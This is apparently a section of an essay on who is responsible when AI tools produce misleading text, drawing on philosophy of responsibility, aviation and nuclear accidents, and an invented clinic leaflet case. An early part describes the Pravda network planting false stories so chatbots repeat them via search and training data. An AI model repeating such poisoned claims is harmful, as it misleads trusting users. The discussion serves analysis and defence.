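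### Stories planted for chatbots to repeat

Propagandists can also reach a chatbot's users without using the chatbot. They publish a false story on many websites so that it turns up in the chatbot's web searches or in the text developers use to train models. A user who asks an innocent question then gets the story from a tool she trusts.

The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read the sites, so researchers suspected that the articles were meant for search engines and AI models.

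NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false stories from the network. It used three prompts for each story and collected 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the false story in about 33% of them, debunked it in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%. In one prompt, NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He had not banned it, but six of the ten chatbots answered as if he had.

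Later research found that chatbots repeated disinformation much less often. Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots in a study published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review in August 2025. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. The researchers think the problem is mainly one of "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so searches return whatever else is available.

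The two percentages measure different things. NewsGuard chose stories that the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts assumed that the story was true or asked for an article based on it, so its 33% is a poor estimate of what ordinary users get. But a low average is not very reassuring to someone who asks about a subject on which there are few other sources to compete with the planted story. Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, so neither figure describes the tools of late 2026.

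Chatbots that search the web can still pass on false claims, because some of what they find is false. In August 2025 NewsGuard repeated its broader test of false claims in the news and found that chatbots passed on 35% of them, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

When a tool passes on a planted story, the obvious candidates for the bullshitter are the people who planted it, though those who knew it was false are liars. By Fisher's definition, a tool that compared its answer with the planted story has made something like an honest error, while Hicks and his co-authors would still call the answer bullshit. Even if they are right, it would be strange to say this about the tool and leave out the people who planted the story.

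Planting also weakens Cova's output test, which relies on an easy search to expose bullshit. If the same people have filled the search results with copies of their story, the search will seem to confirm it. Ten websites that copied one source are no better evidence than that source alone, but a reader may not notice the copying.

The developer is in a better position to notice, and its role is comparable to that of a company selling other firms' products through a catalogue. In advertising, the FTC tells such companies to ask manufacturers for supporting material instead of just repeating their claims, and to treat a failure to provide it as a yellow "caution light". A developer that lets its tool search the web can't question every website, but it can give less weight to sites that mostly copy one another and have the tool state when a claim comes from a single doubtful source. The ICC's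 guide asks marketers a related question, whether they have protected their AI systems against "poisoning" that could lead to misleading advertisements.

How much we can expect of a developer depends on what it could have known. Since March 2025 anyone in the industry could have read about the Pravda network, so a developer whose tool still cites the network's known sites without a warning has a weak excuse. A newly registered site with a plausible name might fool even a careful developer. A user who asked an honest question and believed the answer has not misled anyone, like the retired teacher before she sent the story to her friends.

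## How to divide responsibility among several parties

Each of the four people behind the story about burned ballots made one clear contribution to it. Hundreds of people at an AI developer may work on one model, and their contributions are harder to tell apart. Suppose one employee gives raters ninety seconds for each answer, without knowing that some answers are about medicines. A colleague adds the medical questions without knowing about the time limit. The raters have no time to look anything up, so they prefer answers that sound confident, and the model learns to give confident wrong answers about medicines. The two employees could have foreseen this only by combining what they knew.

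Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum listed it among four barriers to accountability in computing. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) summarises the other three as bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' owning software without accepting liability for it.

One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. When a technician quickly typed a particular wrong series of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error, as if it had released none. The technician then gave the patient another dose. The machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. So many programmers and executives had worked on it that it was difficult to see what the key individuals had done.

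Someone may still be to blame. In the example of the raters, somebody should have made sure that the person setting the time limit knew what the raters were rating. If nobody had that job, the people who run the company are to blame for not assigning it. Outsiders can rarely find out whether anyone had that job, but for some purposes they don't need to. A woman who got a wrong answer about her medicines can ask the company to explain and correct it without knowing the name of anyone who works there.

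### Whether AI leaves a responsibility gap

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult to find the person to blame, whereas in a responsibility gap there is no such person. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn create such gaps.

Matthias starts his argument with ordinary machines. If someone burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way, he is responsible, because everybody knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias thinks an operating manual serves the same purpose as this common knowledge. The operator can learn from it what the machine will do, which gives her control over the machine and so makes her responsible for it.

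A manual cannot settle who is responsible for a machine that changes its own behaviour. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns from the traffic in the building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings since it was installed. The manufacturer also could not have prevented all such mistakes, because a lift that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for everything they do. He also thinks society will not give them up, so it has to deal with the resulting gap in responsibility.

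Chatbots fit this description only in part. A developer can't predict which false sentences its model will generate, but it usually stops changing the model's network before release. It can therefore test the same network its customers will use, which the lift company can't do.

Matthias's argument is weakest in its treatment of statistics. Knowing how often a product fails can be enough to make a manufacturer blameworthy, as it was for the company whose smoke alarms failed 2% of the time. Matthias grants that a manufacturer might know that 97% of its lifts work almost as well as possible, but he says this doesn't help to assign responsibility because it doesn't guarantee against errors. He comes close to conceding the point in a note, where he says that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings.

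Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, who also wrote the guide to calling bullshit on language models, argues this in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020). One reason to agree with him is that a company can be answerable for an AI tool's error even if nobody is to blame for it.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, does not rule gaps out, but he thinks their defenders have failed to say when they occur. On his definition, there is a gap when two conditions hold:

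- An autonomous system does something for which nobody is responsible, in the sense that it would be unfair to blame anyone.
- Nobody is responsible *because* the system is autonomous.

He then imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not predict or control what it did, but she is obviously to blame because she was careless. Defenders of gaps therefore face a dilemma. If they say that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless people, hardly anyone will believe them. If they say that it excuses only careful people, they have to explain what it excuses them from, since a careful engineer isn't to blame even when something without autonomy fails, such as an ordinary bridge that collapses in a freak storm.

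Königs also argues that gaps would do little harm if they did exist. A careless company is to blame, so a gap could cover only people who had taken proper care, and society loses little by not blaming them. Königs is replying to critics who fear that companies will stop being careful if nobody can fairly blame them, make them pay or punish them.

This is convincing within its scope, but Königs deliberately sets aside the problem of many hands. The fear of blame makes a company careful only if outsiders are likely to discover its carelessness. The employee who allowed raters ninety seconds may be confident that no customer will hear about it. An inability to find out who was careless could therefore cause much of the harm that people expect from responsibility gaps. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept with two narrower ones, "epistemic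 responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". A distinction like this would be useful for AI text, because not knowing who is to blame requires better records, while a real lack of control requires using the tool differently.

Maximilian Kiener goes furthest in the other direction, arguing in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility and that the difficulty is what to do with so much of it. He focuses on answerability in the narrower sense of having to give one's reasons. According to Kiener, someone is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she did nothing wrong.

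His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver shrugged and told the parents that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would be treating them with contempt. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he was being careful. The account can be short, since he may have little to say except that he did his best and failed.

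Most philosophers would not call this responsibility. David Shoemaker, for instance, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's. Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument. Still, his view explains why a developer that has tested its model thoroughly should not simply tell the woman with the two medicines that language models make mistakes. The developer had an obligation to guard against wrong medical advice, and its model gave her wrong advice.

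The view is harder to accept when Kiener extends it to everybody whose work contributed to an accident, including testers, regulators and consultants. A rater who compared forty answers one afternoon may have made the model slightly more confident. If she owes the woman an explanation, so do thousands of other people, and the woman probably wouldn't want to hear from them all. Kiener deals with this by ranking the parties. He says that answerability has no degrees, but that some people have a stronger obligation to answer than others, and it may be appropriate to approach them first.

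### Why shares of blame need not add up

Several parties can each be fully responsible for the same outcome, according to Kiener, who quotes Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If two assassins shoot the same man at the same moment, each with a deadly bullet, each is fully responsible for the death, though neither is solely responsible. On this view, blaming the user for a misleading text does not leave less blame for the developer, as it would if the two had to share a total of 100%.

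Misleading AI text usually requires more than one contribution. Kiener calls this *joint causation* and thinks it is the most common pattern when AI causes harm. In his example, Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone.

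Percentages are misleading in such cases. Suppose the students in a large course ask an AI tool for 1,000 references, the tool invents 30 of them, and the students hand in everything unchecked. All 30 would have been kept from the teachers if the tool had invented none, or if the students had checked every reference and removed the false ones. Measured by how much of the problem a change on each side would have prevented, the tool accounts for 100% and the students for another 100%.

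Kiener discusses Sara Bernstein's principle that a person's responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to her causal contribution. But the size of that contribution depends on what "causing" means. Two assassins might shoot a victim with bullets that are deadly only together, or with bullets that are each deadly alone. If causing means transferring energy, each assassin contributes less in the first case. If it means making a difference, each contributes more in the first case, because the victim would have lived if either had not fired. Measuring energy is of little use for texts, and nobody can show that a tool caused 60% of a false footnote.

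Kiener also relies on the philosopher Alex Kaiserman's principle that how responsible a person is depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relation between them. A user therefore can't reduce her blame just by pointing out that the developer was careless too. She can reduce it by showing that the developer misled her about how reliable the tool was, because she then had less reason to check, given what she knew.

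Germani and Spitale reach a similar conclusion about AI text without using the theory of causation. They spread responsibility over developers, institutions, users and societies, whose laws and expectations affect which uses of AI count as acceptable. They add that this does not dilute anyone's responsibility or make it equal, because each party has a different kind of influence. It is less clear how to blame a society than a developer or a hospital, but voters and legislators can be asked to change a bad rule.

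Compensation, however, has to add up to the loss. If a wrong answer costs a passenger $600, and the airline and the developer each pay him $600, he ends up with twice what he lost. A court may therefore need percentages to divide the payment. A finding that the airline should pay 80% doesn't mean the developer deserves only a fifth of the blame, since the court may have considered which company was easier to sue, what their contract said or who had insurance.

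### The person nearest to the mistake

If people assume there is a fixed amount of blame, they may stop looking for others who are responsible once they have found one person to blame. That is often whoever was closest to the machine. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. They take the blame for a system they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

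One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane stalled, which means its wings no longer produced enough lift. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot did lower the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, as if he had made a mistake. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

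News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. A typical one mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on this type of plane. Elish does not claim that the pilots did everything right, but she objects that the rules left little room for any verdict except pilot error. The authorities certify an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot still counts as having worked, so the failure is attributed to the pilot. Yet research has found that pilots generally become less alert as automation increases, and that people are bad at taking over at the last moment in an emergency.

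A notice telling users to check everything an AI tool generates can have the same effect as the certification rule, because any false statement that gets through then looks like the user's failure. Suppose a company has an employee approve 200 chatbot replies to customers in an eight-hour day. She has two minutes and 24 seconds for each, including reading time. If she misses a false claim, the company can truthfully say that a human approved the reply, even though the people who set her quota had more influence over the result than she did.

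But some people who take the blame are not crumple zones. Stephen Aarons, the lawyer whose brief in a murder appeal contained invented testimony, had the transcript and could have refused to file until he had compared the two. One can tell the cases apart by asking whether the person had enough time and information to find the mistake, and the power to stop the text.

People who work with a machine can also miss out on credit. When Airbus introduced its first airliner of this kind in the 1980s, an aviation expert said the computers would protect everyone aboard from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Elish observes that people treat automation as superior to humans until something goes wrong, and then expect the human to have done better than the machine.

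Users of AI tools can also deserve blame for bad output without deserving much credit for good output. A student who hands in an excellent AI-written essay gets little credit, because praise for an essay is usually praise for thinking and writing, and she did little of either. If the essay is full of errors, she gets the blame because she handed it in. Failing to do a simple check can be enough to deserve blame.

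The imbalance is harder to defend when someone else decides how the work is done. If an employer orders his staff to write with an AI tool, tells customers how efficient his company has become, and calls each error an employee's oversight, he takes credit for the decision and leaves its risks to his staff. Users also deserve credit for what they contribute. A doctor who gives a chatbot the evidence for an information sheet and then corrects its draft has contributed most of the sheet's value, even if she wrote few of its sentences.

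### What public opinion can settle

Asking a large number of people who deserves blame for a misleading text is not a reliable way to find out, because their answers depend on things that have little to do with what anyone deserves. In 1979, part of the core of a reactor melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Operators had shut off pumps they should have left running. But Elish explains that the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tank that mattered, so they had to infer it from another tank, which was misleading because it stayed full. The managers had also known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the trouble.

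The technicians who operated the Therac-25 largely escaped this kind of blame. Elish suggests this was partly because the public heard about the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A survey taken a week after an accident might therefore give a very different result from one taken after the inquiry, even though people would be judging the same conduct.

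Psychologists have found that judgements of responsibility also depend on what could have happened instead. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) examines one version of this, how easily someone else could have taken the person's place. The experiments are not about AI, but someone judging an employee who passed on a chatbot's false answer may also wonder whether her colleagues would have done the same. If they all would have, that may be a sign that her employer gave them too little time or training. It doesn't show that passing on the answer was acceptable, since they could all have been careless.

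If survey respondents have to divide 100 points of blame among the user, the company and the AI, someone who thinks the user and the company are both fully to blame has to answer 50 and 50, the same as someone who thinks both are only half to blame. It would be better to ask about each party separately, and to ask who deserves blame and who should put things right in separate questions. Including the AI in the list also suggests that blaming it makes sense, which is part of the dispute.

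A company can still use surveys to learn whom its customers will complain about, and a legislator can use them to learn whether people would accept a new rule as fair. But judging whether a complaint is justified requires looking at what the parties knew and did.

### A wrong dose in a clinic's leaflet

In an invented but realistic case, a family clinic buys its staff a chatbot that runs on a large developer's model. In its documentation, the developer reports that the model gets 2% of dosage questions wrong when it answers from training alone and almost none when it can consult a medicines database. The developer also tells customers there to connect a database before they use the model for dosages.

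The clinic's manager has received the documentation but does not open it, and nobody connects a database. He wants the nurses to start using the chatbot on Monday, so he writes to them that it is reliable on dosages, without knowing whether this is true.

A nurse is preparing a leaflet for parents about a children's fever syrup, which the clinic hands out in small bottles without printed instructions. The correct dose is 5 ml, up to four times a day. She asks the chatbot for the dose, and it answers 10 ml, up to four times a day. She copies this into the leaflet, although she could have found the correct dose in two minutes in a reference book in the next room. The leaflet carries the clinic's name. Receptionists give out 60 copies before a pharmacist notices the error. One child becomes ill, spends a night in hospital and recovers.

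The table records what each party knew, controlled and gained, and what it can now repair.

| Party | Knowledge | Control | Benefit | Ability to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knew the 2% error rate, but not this answer | Trained the model and could have blocked dosage answers without a database | Fees from the clinic | Can change the model and warn other clinics |
| Manager | Could have read about the error rate | Decided what the nurses used the chatbot for and what to tell them about it | A quick start and cheaper leaflets | Can recall the leaflets, contact the families and connect a database |
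| Nurse | Could have found the right dose in two minutes | Decided what to put in the leaflet | A little time saved | Can explain where the figure came from and correct it |
| Parents | Had only the leaflet | Gave the syrup, but had no reason to doubt the dose | None, since the leaflet was wrong | Can tell the clinic how much syrup they gave |

The chatbot has no row because it probably can't know or gain anything in the relevant sense, and it can't repair anything unless a person makes it. Benefit matters because those who profit from a risk have less reason to complain if they are asked to pay for reducing it or for the damage, though benefiting does not in itself make anyone blameworthy.

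The line about 10 ml is bullshit by both Cova's test and Fisher's, because an easy search would expose it and nothing checked it before the nurse saw it. But no person bullshitted in producing it. The nurse believed the line and wanted the parents to have the right dose, so her error was careless but honest.

The manager is the bullshitter, and his bullshit is a different sentence, his claim that the chatbot was reliable on dosages. He didn't know whether this was true and would have written it either way, because it suited his plan for Monday. It is also hard bullshit if he wanted the nurses to think he had checked. Somebody who examined only the leaflet would miss this claim, although it is a large part of why the nurse trusted the chatbot.

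The manager deserves the most blame. He could have read the warning or had the clinic's pharmacist test the chatbot on dosage questions. Asking 150 independent questions would have taken two and a half hours at a minute each and, with an error rate of 2%, would have had about a 95% chance of exposing at least one mistake.

The nurse deserves some blame too. Her manager's assurance made it more reasonable to trust the chatbot, but a nurse knows that a wrong dose can harm a child, and she had the book and the time to check it. If the clinic publicly blamed the incident on "a nursing error" and sent her on a training course, its explanation would be true, but she would become a crumple zone, taking the blame for the manager's decision. If the dose had been correct, he would probably have got the credit for producing leaflets so quickly.

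It is less clear whether the developer is to blame. It had measured the problem, and in its warning it named the risky use and explained how to make it safer. But it could perhaps have made the model decline dosage questions until a customer connected a database. If this block would have been cheap to build and would not have hindered other customers, such as researchers who work with published dosages, the developer relied too heavily on a document that busy managers don't read. In that case it deserves some blame, though less than the manager. If the block would have made the model useless for many legitimate purposes, the developer may deserve no blame.

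The clinic has to answer to the parents first. The leaflet carries its name, so the false dose is its statement, and it is the only party that can reach all 60 families. It should tell them the correct dose at once and explain honestly what happened, without waiting to settle its dispute with the developer. Germani and Spitale argue that an institution is responsible for letting unverified AI text into consequential work, so the clinic remains responsible as an organisation even if it dismisses the manager. The nurse should acknowledge her part to the parents of the sick child. The developer should explain to the clinic why the model gave this answer and find out whether other clinics are running the model without a database.

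Suppose the child's parents have lost $900 in wages and hospital costs. The clinic could pay them the whole sum and then try to recover part of it from the developer. The parents should receive $900 in total however the two companies divide the cost, and the nurse's blame is the same whether or not she pays any of it.

The developer would be in a far worse position if its documentation had instead stated that the model was reliable on dosages without a database, and the employee who wrote this had seen no test results and did not care what they would show. The developer would then have told its customers something important without caring whether it was true, so there would be a second bullshitter. It could no longer point to its warning, and it would also have to contact every clinic that received the document.

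This doesn't reduce the manager's blame, because he never opened the documentation, and his message to the nurses was as much bullshit as before. His position would improve only if he had read the false claim and believed it, since he would then have been passing on what a supplier had told him. He would still have been careless not to try the chatbot out, but not a bullshitter. The nurse's position is the same in every version, because she knew nothing about the documentation and could still have checked the book in the next room.
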